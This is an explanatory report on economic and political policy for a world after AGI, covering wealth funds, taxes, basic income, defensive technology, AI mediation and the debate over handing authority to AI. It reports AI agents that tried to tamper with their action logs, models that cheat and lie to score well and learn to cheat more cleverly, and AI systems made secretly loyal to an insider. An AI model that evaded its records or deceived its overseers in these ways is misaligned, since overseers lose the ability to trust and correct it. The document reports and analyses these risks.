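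Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, nevertheless concludes that total wages would be higher after AGI than before it. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much on average. The apparent contradiction with Korinek and Suh comes from different starting points. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation also leaves wages no lower than in an economy without automation. But today's workers earn far more than that because they work with machines, so neither result guarantees anyone their present salary.

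Restrepo's zone would need land and energy, and the AGI economy might outbid it for both. He thinks AGI would help expand the supply, while Korinek and Suh treat some resources as permanently fixed. Restrepo also expects a rough transition if computing power is plentiful but automation has to wait for new algorithms, because each breakthrough could suddenly cut some workers' pay.

Evidence from the labour market is mixed. Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports a Stanford study of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, which found their employment was 19% lower than it would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the least exposed ones. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among new American graduates that summer. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports weaker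 growth in French vacancies for exposed jobs at every level of experience, though the researchers can't say how much of this is due to AI.

### Keeping some work for people

Governments could try to protect wages directly. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society chooses to reserve for humans, such as judge and priest. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

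Slowing automation in general would also support wages. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would leave automation alone for 14 years and then slow it. The lost output would be small at first, but eventually the country would give up almost everything it could have produced. The policy would be hard to maintain if a neighbouring country had no similar rule, or if AI judges turned out to be fairer than human ones.

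### Moving taxes from labour to capital

If income moves from workers to the owners of machines, governments can tax the owners. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents this as one of several ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI warns that AI could erode the taxes that pay for Social Security and Medicaid, the American public pension and health programmes, according to InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*. As remedies, OpenAI suggests higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate taxes on lasting profits from AI, and taxes related to automated labour, according to The Decoder.

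The main cost is slower growth, because people invest less when they keep less of the return. In Korinek and Suh's model, the long-run growth rate after full automation is the return on capital (50%) minus depreciation (10%) and a discount for impatience (4%), all divided by 2:

(0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 18% a year

A 20% tax on that return would lower it to 40% and growth to 13%. After ten years the economy would be more than a third smaller than without the tax, though still over three times its original size. The tax could also hurt workers if it came too early. Wages hold up under automation only if investment keeps pace. With the tax, they would collapse if machines took over more than 13% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 18% without it. A tax on land or minerals would avoid this problem, because taxing them doesn't reduce how much of them exists.

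Collecting the money may be harder than choosing the rate. A data centre can't easily leave the country, but a company can assign its patents and profits to a subsidiary abroad. RAND therefore recommends international coordination on AI taxes. Governments would also have to define automated labour before they could tax it. The definition would clearly cover a bank that replaces 500 clerks with software, but it's less clear whether it would cover a new bank that used software from the start.

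### A public wealth fund

A government could instead own part of the AI economy and pay the returns to its citizens. OpenAI proposes a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, but leaves open how to finance it. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If the fund kept all these shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

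AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes the senator's bill to impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per American. To pay everyone $20,000 a year at the same payout rate, the fund would have to be about 20 times as large, or $140 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

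At today's share prices, even a fund that owned half of the AI industry wouldn't pay people enough to live on. The payments would become large only if AI companies grew enormously, which is also when people would be most likely to lose their wages, so a fund is a good form of insurance.

The usual precedent is Alaska's Permanent Fund. Alaska set it up in 1976 to save some of its oil revenue and paid the first dividend in 1982, as MPost's *AGI Is Here, And The Clock Is Ticking* recounts. The fund now holds $86 billion. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points out that Alaskans' payments vary from year to year as the state government draws on the fund for its own budget. Norway's fund has tighter rules, which let politicians spend no more than 3% of it each year.

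Fortune (2026) warns that AI companies may turn out to be unprofitable. Sanders replies that the public can't lose money in a crash. It wouldn't lose an investment, because it wouldn't have paid for the shares, but a family that had come to rely on the dividend would still lose income. The fund would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. A safety rule that delayed a profitable model would cut everyone's payment, so voters might oppose it.

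### A windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. For example, a company might pledge half of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company that made a $5 trillion profit would owe $1.9 trillion, or about $230 for each person on Earth.

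The promise costs almost nothing today because no company earns anywhere near that much, so it is easy to sign. The money could go to people in any country without a new tax or treaty.

Such a pledge is also easy to abandon, like the AGI clause in Microsoft and OpenAI's contract or the AI companies' pledges to pause. A binding contract would be stronger, particularly if an independent foundation could sue to enforce it. But a company with $5 trillion in annual profits would be richer than most governments, and it could offer the foundation a choice between a smaller sum now and years in court.

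### A basic income for everyone

A universal basic income is a regular payment to every person, with no conditions. At $10 a day, a worldwide scheme would cost:

$10 × 365 days × 8.2 billion people ≈ $30 trillion a year

That is about a quarter of current world output and close to the output of the United States. If the world economy were ten times larger, the same payments would take 2.5% of it. Ten dollars might also buy more by then, because machines would make many goods cheaper, but rent could rise if people and AI companies competed for the same land.

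Wages might collapse well before the economy had grown tenfold, which would take about 14 years at 18% growth a year. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, when growth at that rate would have made the economy only about two-thirds larger. The payments would then cost around 15% of world output. Governments would have to borrow, start with smaller payments, or limit them to people who had lost their jobs.

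Even at 2.5%, most of the money would have to cross borders, because the largest AI companies are in the United States and China while most of the recipients live elsewhere. If those two countries produced half of world output and paid the full amount, it would cost them 5% of their output every year. Rich countries have long aimed to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most miss that target. A Nigerian family can't vote in American elections, and after AGI it might have no labour or goods to sell that Americans needed.

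The payments would also give the paying countries power over the countries that receive them. Before an important vote at the United Nations, a government that supports another country's citizens can threaten to stop paying them. If it paid the other country's government instead, that government might keep the money. Poor countries would be safer if they owned shares in AI companies before AGI arrived, though the current owners would have to sell or give away those shares while they still looked like a good investment.

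### Shares of computing power

Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. In one version, each citizen would own an equal share of the country's computing capacity and could use it or rent it to a company. The payments would rise automatically as computing power grew. Each share would need to be a percentage of the total, because a fixed number of computations would be a shrinking part of the economy.

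But chips wear out, so someone has to pay for new ones. If citizens collected all the returns, private companies would have no reason to build more data centres. The public would have to reinvest part of its income or leave some of the returns to those companies.

Computing power may also be the wrong thing to own. Korinek and Suh find that it could earn very high returns at first, but may earn no more than other capital once there is enough of it. If land or energy then became the main shortage, its owners would collect much of the income. A broad wealth fund would protect people better than owning computing power alone. If people could sell their shares, many might do so when short of money, as Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s.

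OpenAI also calls for a "Right to AI", which would give people affordable access to useful systems through places such as schools and libraries. This access is worth having, but it doesn't replace an income. Someone with a free AI lawyer could get help with an eviction notice, but couldn't earn a living by selling legal advice if everyone else had the same lawyer.

### Would property rights survive?

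Wealth funds, shares of computing power and private savings can support people only if governments keep respecting ownership. They will probably continue to do so to some extent, because rich owners would all want secure property and investors are reluctant to build data centres that a government might seize. The courts could also intervene. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a congressional report warning that the Sanders bill could face constitutional challenges.

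The bill shows how awkward it is to rely on property rights. If the courts blocked it, they would protect ownership but leave most people owning very little. If they allowed it, everyone would get a stake, but a later government could use the same power to take it away.

Owners are protected today partly by what a government would lose if it seized their property. A government that seizes an oil company may lose the engineers who know how to run it, and foreign investors may stay away for years. If AI could run the company and the government had enough machinery to build more, the government would lose much less. Large owners might still be able to defend themselves with private AI systems or influence over officials. A retired teacher with 50 shares in a pension fund would have neither, so she could lose her shares even if billionaires kept their property.

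They also don't help people who own no property. The richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares, according to Gardels. Small savers could fall behind even if their property were safe. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. The teacher spends half her return and reinvests the rest, while a billionaire reinvests nearly everything. After 20 years, her savings have grown almost sevenfold and his about 38-fold. She can buy far more of anything that machines can make, but she is less likely than before to outbid him for a house by the sea.

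A pension or a dividend is only as secure as its owner's political power, because a government can cut the payments. People who can vote out a government that does so are much better protected than people who can only ask it not to.

### Would constitutional limits hold?

States may serve their citizens less well once they no longer need them as workers or soldiers, so any political safeguard has to work even when the state doesn't need its citizens. Constitutions depend heavily on the state needing people. A court has no army, so when it rules against a president, it relies on officials and soldiers to obey.

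A legislature could require the AI systems in the army and the police to refuse illegal orders. It could also require several independent bodies, such as the supreme court and both houses of parliament, to approve any change to those systems' instructions. These rules might prevent a coup even without human soldiers, because the machines would refuse to help with one. But an insider could still make the systems secretly loyal to a person or group. The systems would also have to decide what was legal if the president and the court each accused the other of breaking the constitution. These rules need to be in place before the machines replace human soldiers, while a president who wanted to defy the rules would still need people's help.

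### Would it help to spread computing power?

If several countries and companies have powerful AI, each can resist another's attempt to dominate it. This safeguard doesn't depend on anyone's need for workers, so it may last longer than a court's authority. But it doesn't necessarily protect citizens from their own governments or companies, since five autocrats could keep a stable balance of power for a century. Spreading computing power more widely, to cities or ordinary people, would protect citizens better but would also make it harder to stop someone from using AI to design a biological weapon.

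Schemes that spread income can concentrate control. Under the Sanders bill, a commission of seven people would manage the fund and use its voting shares to block corporate decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, so a president with a friendly Senate could gain great influence over the AI industry by appointing four loyalists. It would be safer to let citizens elect some of the commissioners, or to divide the shares among several funds with separate boards.

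### Access to the best systems

Citizens with good AI could check whether a 3,000-page law took away their rights, or find where the dividend money had gone. OpenAI supports broad access, but it says taking part in the AI economy shouldn't depend on having "the most powerful models", some of which may need controls for safety. That may be reasonable for running a business, but political power depends more on relative ability, and a citizen with an adequate model could be at a serious disadvantage against a ministry with the best one.

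Access through a company's servers also lasts only as long as the company and the government allow it. People could keep using a model they had downloaded onto their own computers, but it would gradually fall behind newer models. And when people expose an abuse, others still have to act to end it. Journalists have often brought down corrupt ministers because voters, prosecutors or colleagues acted on their reporting, so access to AI helps most where elections and courts still work.

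### Citizens' assemblies and AI delegates

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of residents hears evidence on a question, discusses it and makes recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly could decide how to divide the income from AI, and random selection means nobody can bribe its members years in advance. But most assemblies only advise, and a government that needed nothing from its people could ignore the advice.

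AI delegates would let far more people take part in lawmaking. Each person would have an AI that learned their views and negotiated for them, so millions of people could work out the details of a tax law together. The main risk is the influence this would give to whoever supplies the models. If one company's AI represented 10 million voters, an undetected bias that changed the position of 2% of its delegates would move 200,000 votes. People would need a choice of suppliers and a way to test whether their delegates represented them accurately.

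Neither method would have much force if the government could ignore the result. An assembly would have more force if the army's AI systems rejected any change to their instructions that it had not approved. A would-be dictator would then have to persuade a new group of randomly chosen citizens each time he wanted a change, whether or not the state still needed their work. He might still try to seize the data centres that ran those systems, so the people who guarded them would matter as much as the assembly.

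## Which technologies do planners want built first?

Several plans for life after AGI depend on technology that doesn't work yet. A power-sharing agreement between two governments needs reliable inspection, and AI delegates are little use to citizens who can't check whether the delegates represent them. Some planners therefore want to speed up the development of protective technologies so that they exist before the dangers they protect against.

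### Changing the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential from ever being built, but could influence which technologies came first. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent groups had the weapons.

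Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the idea to AI. Companies will probably build most valuable tools soon after they become possible, so nobody could bring one forward by decades, but a few months could be enough. Suppose AI will become able to design a pandemic virus 24 months from now, and a system that spots suspicious DNA orders will be ready in 27 months. Finishing the system four months early would put it in place a month before AI could design the virus.

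To speed up such tools, Forethought recommends collecting training data for neglected tasks, writing tests that developers can compete on, and persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for the work. A small team can do much of this on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires agreement among rivals. Forethought would like about 30% of the people working on existential risks to focus on these tools now.

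In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, adds a political condition. He calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technology that favours defence without giving more power to a central authority. Making everyone wear a camera might stop many terrorists, but it would fail this condition because the people watching could become a danger themselves.

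Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, pocket devices can detect the virus within a day or so after it is identified, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when their device alerts them, and the outbreak dies out. For example, if filtered air had already cut the number of people each patient infects to two, and the careful 60% infected nobody, the average would fall to 0.8, too low to sustain the outbreak. The idea has also attracted some money. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's original essay.

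The main difficulty is that most AI capabilities help attackers as well as defenders. An AI that finds holes in software lets a company repair them and a criminal exploit them. The company has an advantage if it can scan its code before release. But when it publishes a repair, it also reveals where the hole was, and a hospital may take months to install the update. Whether the capability protects anyone therefore depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act.

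It is very hard to hurt anyone with an air filter, so the case for building protective technology first is strongest for equipment like this. The case is weaker for the general tools for thinking and bargaining that make up much of Forethought's list.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that inventors will keep to Buterin's criteria. Their culture would have to keep rewarding defensive work, perhaps for centuries, and incentives often shape culture. The problem could appear much sooner, for example if a start-up that builds software to protect networks finds that armies will pay more for a version that attacks them.

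### Tools for reasoning

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for AI tools for reasoning to be in wide use before rapid change begins. Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools* expresses hope that they could give many kinds of people a more accurate picture of their situation. For example, a health minister's AI assistant could trace each claim in a briefing to its source and point out which conclusions depended on a single weak study. If someone later retracted the study, the assistant could list every plan that had relied on it.

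Forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning forecasting bots in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts into one. Recalibration also helped. If events that a bot called 70% likely had happened 80% of the time, its maker could adjust its later 70% forecasts towards 80%.

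On yes-or-no questions, recalibration improved the bots' average Brier score by 0.016. This score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The improvement is small but useful, about the same as forecasting 73% instead of 70% for an event that then happens. The makers of better bots also tended to use more search services, though this may be because skilled makers do more of everything.

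In June 2026, 185 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 98% chance that an AI would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. Tournaments need questions that can be settled fairly soon, so even a clear victory would not prove that AI can foresee what planners most want to know, such as whether a treaty will hold for 20 years.

Policy advice is even harder to score. If a government follows an AI's advice and unemployment falls, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Forethought suggests collecting examples of identified mistakes, which developers could use to train assistants that warn decision-makers. An assistant trained on a hundred failed hospital mergers might detect the next one, but a decision about AGI may not resemble anything in the collection.

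There is better evidence that AI can change what people believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then had a three-round conversation with a version of GPT-4, which responded to their reasons. Others talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

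That model is now several generations old. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The newer finding makes the older one less reassuring. GPT-4 was instructed to argue against the conspiracy theories, but someone could instruct a stronger model to argue for them. Very persuasive AI could make a society's beliefs more or less accurate, depending on who runs the systems and what they want. So a trial of a reasoning tool should measure whether people's beliefs become more accurate. One way would be to give people a mix of true and false claims, without telling the AI which are which, and see whether people get better at telling them apart.

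Buterin admires Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write corrections to misleading posts. A correction appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so a large group of partisans can't publish one alone. Reasoning tools could use a similar rule, though a claim can win support from both sides and still be false.

### Tools for agreement

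Buyers and sellers, neighbours, and governments often fail to make deals that would leave both sides better off. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes several ways AI could help them.

AI mediation is the best tested of these technologies. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine helps a group write a statement about a divisive question. Each member writes an opinion. One model drafts many statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose a statement, then revises it after the members criticise it.

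In a 2024 study with more than 5,000 participants, people preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The advantage was modest, but one AI mediator can serve thousands of groups at once. However, participants don't have to give anything up to approve a statement, so villagers who agree on a statement about housing may still fight over whose land the houses are built on.

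Bargaining requires people to give something up, which gives them a reason to lie. In Forethought's design, each side would tell its wishes to its own AI delegate, and the delegates would talk through a neutral mediator that reveals nothing without permission. Suppose a seller will accept any price above $60 and a buyer will pay up to $100. A mediator that splits the difference would set the price at $80. If the buyer claims that her limit is $70, the price falls to $65 and she saves $15. But if the seller also lies and says he needs $90, the mediator finds no deal, and they lose the $40 they could have shared.

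Economists have proved that no mediator can remove this problem completely without giving up some good deals. Forethought hopes to design systems in which lying rarely helps or is hard to do well. It admits that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today, and that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve a person's real interests instead of pleasing them in the short term. It suggests starting with smaller experiments, such as letting AI delegates negotiate the temperature of an office.

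AI could also settle disputes after people have made a deal. A cheap, neutral arbitrator would make small contracts worth signing, because neither side would have to fear a long court case. In Forethought's sketch, either side could pay a small fee to have an AI review the decision again, or a larger fee to involve people. A sensible trial would give an AI and a human arbitrator the same evidence and compare their decisions, but only the human's decision would count. Today's systems can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world, so it would be easier to start with disputes about online services.

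Some deals fail because one side can't show what it has without giving it away. For example, once an inventor has explained an idea, the buyer no longer needs to pay for it. An AI negotiator could inspect the idea, decide whether to buy it, and then have its memory erased. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market in which AI agents traded information this way. Agents that could inspect information before buying it gave better answers to their users' questions.

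The seller still has to know that the memory is gone, so the negotiator would have to run on hardware whose memory the buyer can't secretly copy. The negotiator's decision also reveals information, because if it examines a secret formula and offers nothing, the buyer learns that the formula is probably worthless.

A similar arrangement could help verify treaties. Two governments might agree to limit the size of AI training runs but refuse to let each other's inspectors see their software. An AI inspector could examine the records inside a data centre and report only whether the run was within the limit. Forethought points out that such an inspector could be trusted with secrets that a human might leak. But both governments would first have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector, and the records might be fake. Relying on AI inspection alone would be reckless for a treaty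 about superintelligence.

Tools that help people cooperate can also help them conspire. Companies could use confidential negotiators to fix prices, and officers could use them to plan a coup without revealing themselves too early. Tools that enforce promises can also enforce threats. If a government can bind itself to attack unless its neighbour surrenders land, every government has a reason to make such a commitment before the others do. Forethought still expects careful versions of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to resist the conspirators. It isn't yet confident which versions those are.

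### Identity, records and liability for AI agents

An AI agent can already book flights, write software and send money, often with little supervision. People need a way to know whom an unfamiliar agent works for. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents, which agents would rely on much as banks rely on secure web connections.

When an AI agent orders chemicals from a supplier, a digital identity could show which company runs it and that a real customer has authorised the purchase. A record of the agent's actions would let investigators trace the order, and a way to reverse transactions would help if the agent made a mistake. Parts of this already exist. For example, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, lets shoppers sign digital permissions that show a merchant what their agent may buy.

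Identity systems work best on agents whose owners want to be identified. A criminal's agent can steal an identity or do without one, so suppliers would have to refuse unidentified agents for anything dangerous. The records also have to be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with theirs during the break-in at Hugging Face. If every agent's actions can be traced to a named person, a government could use the records to track everyone's life in detail, the sort of central power Buterin wants to avoid.

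Once investigators know who was responsible, the law has to decide who pays. Buterin prefers to hold the user liable first, because the user decides what the AI does. A user who might have to pay for the damage has a reason to choose a system that follows instructions closely. But a student with $5,000 can't pay for a $10 million disaster, so Buterin would also hold liable the companies that develop the AI or offer it as a service, since they can afford to be careful and have a lot of influence over its safety.

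His most unusual suggestion is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give laboratories a strong reason to protect their DNA-printing machines. But it would be harsh to bankrupt a small clinic because a superhuman hacker got into its computers, so a fair law would probably hold the clinic liable only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions.

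Buterin likes liability because it doesn't depend on details that soon go out of date. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for a reported $6 million. But liability works poorly for the worst disasters, since no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. It also hardly affects armies, which Buterin considers the likeliest source of a catastrophe from superintelligence.

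### Aligning institutions along with AI

Aligned AI can still do harm when an institution with bad goals uses it. A video company that earns money for each minute people watch, for example, could use it to keep teenagers awake until three in the morning.

At the July 2025 workshop, Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued that researchers should align AI and institutions together. He and his colleagues call this "full-stack alignment", and they want AI systems, markets and regulators to use richer descriptions of what people value.

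Lowe and his colleagues see problems with the two usual methods of describing people's values. Developers can infer preferences from people's choices, but they might then conclude that a gambler values gambling when he may be desperate to stop. They can also write values down in ordinary language, but two people who both support "freedom" may want opposite policies. Lowe and his colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would have enough structure to separate lasting values from passing impulses and to show how values depend on the situation.

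Researchers at the institute tested an early version in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as a request for advice about abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in such a situation. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that context, and their answers formed a map called a moral graph. About 89% felt well represented, and a similar share thought the result was fair even if their own value hadn't won.

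That is an encouraging result on a topic where Americans rarely agree. But the participants were describing good advice, and nobody lost money or power as a result. The video company would lose both if a regulator made it serve its viewers' deeper values, so it would fight the regulator however good the map was. Full-stack alignment has a convincing diagnosis and some promising ways to find out what people want, but it still needs a way to make powerful institutions act on the answer.

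Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, suggested at the same workshop that researchers could learn from corporations, since aligning a company with the public good raises many of the same problems as aligning AI. There are centuries of evidence about what happens when directors ignore their shareholders and which remedies work.

### Two scenarios for 2035

Existential Hope, a programme at the Foresight Institute, has tried to show what the world might look like if people built some of these technologies first. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and wrote two scenarios in 2025. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

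In the tool-AI scenario, people build powerful AI systems that help them but can do little independently. An AI might design a hundred possible drugs, for example, while scientists decide which to test. Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred this future, at least in the near term. Erkers's programme doesn't treat it as permanent. One of the people who wrote the scenario said the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution that would let people develop AGI later, when they were better prepared.

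Governments would have to restrict highly autonomous general systems, and companies would have to give up products they already sell. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, was one of the experts consulted for the scenario. In the institute's 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he called for legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

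A programmer can easily turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers automatically. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will also outcompete tools, because a firm that waits for a person to approve every step is slower. Companies have since deployed agents on a very large scale. Rules requiring tool AI would therefore have to roll back an existing industry, and a single large country could undermine them by refusing to join.

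Even if tool AI succeeds, it could still leave a few people with too much power. If excellent tools let a thousand loyal officials do the work of a million, a dictator doesn't need an autonomous AI. The scenario includes public wealth funds, but those would protect people's incomes better than their political influence.

The d/acc scenario relies on many local defences instead of a worldwide limit. Neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries that earn money from the grid in normal times and supply power when it fails. Local farms supply some food in an emergency, and scientists share more of their work openly. Governments would need to pay for protection that no single buyer will fund, such as clean air in every school. Companies would need to publish designs and compete without locking customers in.

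This approach requires less international agreement, because a town that installs air filters is safer whatever other countries do. But refitting millions of buildings takes a long time, and some of the measures look expensive. One commenter pointed out that batteries still cost far too much to store several days' electricity. The scenario itself warns of "resilience inequality", in which rich towns can withstand disasters that poor ones can't. Spreading AI widely would also give more people the means to attack, and with some weapons, a single failure of even very good defences might be catastrophic.

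Critics in AI safety told Buterin that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't enough time to rely on speeding up good technologies, and people must also slow the dangerous ones. He found this the most compelling argument against his original essay. He first proposes legal liability. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

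One proposal would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in ordinary laptops. The hardware would run only if it received signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the bodies couldn't secretly exempt one country.

At the tenfold annual growth in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 90% cut would undo about one year of growth, and a 99% cut about two. Researchers could keep improving their methods during the pause, which would erase some of the time gained. If all three signatures were required, whoever controlled one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI, even though the plan is meant to promote decentralisation.

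The two scenarios would work better together, a possibility Erkers discussed on the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Limits on autonomous systems would give towns and hospitals time to build defences, and better defences would reduce the damage if someone broke the limits. Buterin already recommends building AI as a tool for now. His emergency switch would also need an early start, because it can stop only machines that contain the chip, and companies are filling new data centres with machines that lack it.

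## Should people keep control, hand it over, or not build such systems?

If AI comes to make better decisions than people do, someone still has to settle whose decisions count. People could deliberately hand authority to the AI, keep authority themselves and treat the AI as very capable staff, or refuse to build anything so powerful. In late 2026 the leading AI companies argued publicly over this choice, although nearly everyone who spoke up claimed to favour human control.

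### Automating a task and giving up authority

People keep control of an AI system if they can overrule it and enforce their decision. A hospital that lets AI read its X-rays has automated a task without transferring authority, because its board can still check the results, change supplier or go back to human radiologists. The hospital would have transferred authority if the AI also set the budget, hired the managers and could ignore the board's objections.

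Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws roughly this line. In a post of 25 November 2026, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he calls handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He has mixed views about AI that drives cars, designs cancer drugs or writes whole programs. Even there he thinks limits may make sense, for example on AI that builds its own successors or on automation that puts people out of work faster than they can adapt.

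Governments already delegate a lot without giving up authority. Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates but can rewrite the bank's mandate. Delegation becomes harder to distinguish from a handover when nobody uses the power to overrule. Suppose a finance minister has accepted an AI's budget every year for twenty years, and nobody left in her ministry could write one. She has the legal right to reject the AI's budget, but she would have nothing to put in its place. Enough automation can therefore result in a handover that nobody chose, the unplanned loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

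### The case for handing over

The argument from competence is that people often govern badly and an AI might do better. Leaders start wars out of pride, neglect slow dangers and favour their friends. An AI that understood medicine and economics better than any cabinet, and had no relatives to favour, might prevent a famine that human leaders would have let happen by mistake. If so, more people would die if humans insisted on making the decisions.

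The argument from competition is that people will lose control anyway. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* is an essay giving the personal views of Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures. He imagines a business whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than even AI-assisted people can. Managers who insisted on approving everything would only slow it down, so they would have a strong incentive to give up control. Ball considers this a bad outcome. Someone who thinks it unavoidable might prefer to hand control deliberately to an AI that cares about people, while people can still choose the terms.

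*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who reasons much this way. He doesn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists, and he most fears that everyone might die.

The competence of AI systems would be a reason to want a handover. Competition is only a reason to expect that people will lose control, and someone who expects this could equally conclude that governments should change the rules of competition.

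The main difficulty is knowing what one is handing power to. Suppose, with invented values, that continued human rule is worth 100, permanent rule by a trustworthy AI is worth 110, and permanent rule by an untrustworthy one is worth 0. If p is the chance that the AI is trustworthy, a handover is the better bet only when:

110p > 100, which means p > 91%

If human rule had a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth zero, its expected value would be only 70, and the threshold would fall to 64%. So someone with little faith in AI can still favour a handover if they have even less faith in people.

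A government could also let AI advise and administer while keeping the power to dismiss it. Suppose this is worth 108 if the AI is trustworthy and 100 if it isn't, because people notice in time and remove it. If a permanent handover is worth 110 with a trustworthy AI and 0 otherwise, it is better only when 110p is greater than 100 + 8p, where p is the probability that the AI is trustworthy. That requires p to be above about 98%. It is optimistic to assume that people would notice in time, but after a permanent handover they couldn't remove the AI even if they did.

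Nobody can currently justify confidence close to these levels. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures on the evidence in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. An AI might behave well for years because good behaviour scored well, and its record would then be a poor guide to how it would act once nobody could remove it.

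Amodei's objection to government by AI would apply even if the AI were trustworthy. He thinks legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency, and he gives the same answer to advocates of autocracy, who have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy.

Handing control to a reliably benevolent AI is only partly comparable to accepting an autocrat. Much of the ordinary case against autocrats concerns faults that such an AI wouldn't share, such as corruption and a weakness for flatterers. The remaining objection is that the governed never consented. Voters could consent in a referendum, but their grandchildren would live under a ruler they hadn't chosen and couldn't vote out.

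### The dispute over "handoverism"

Ball first presented his essay as a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people agreed that this was inevitable, but not necessarily that it was good. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future".

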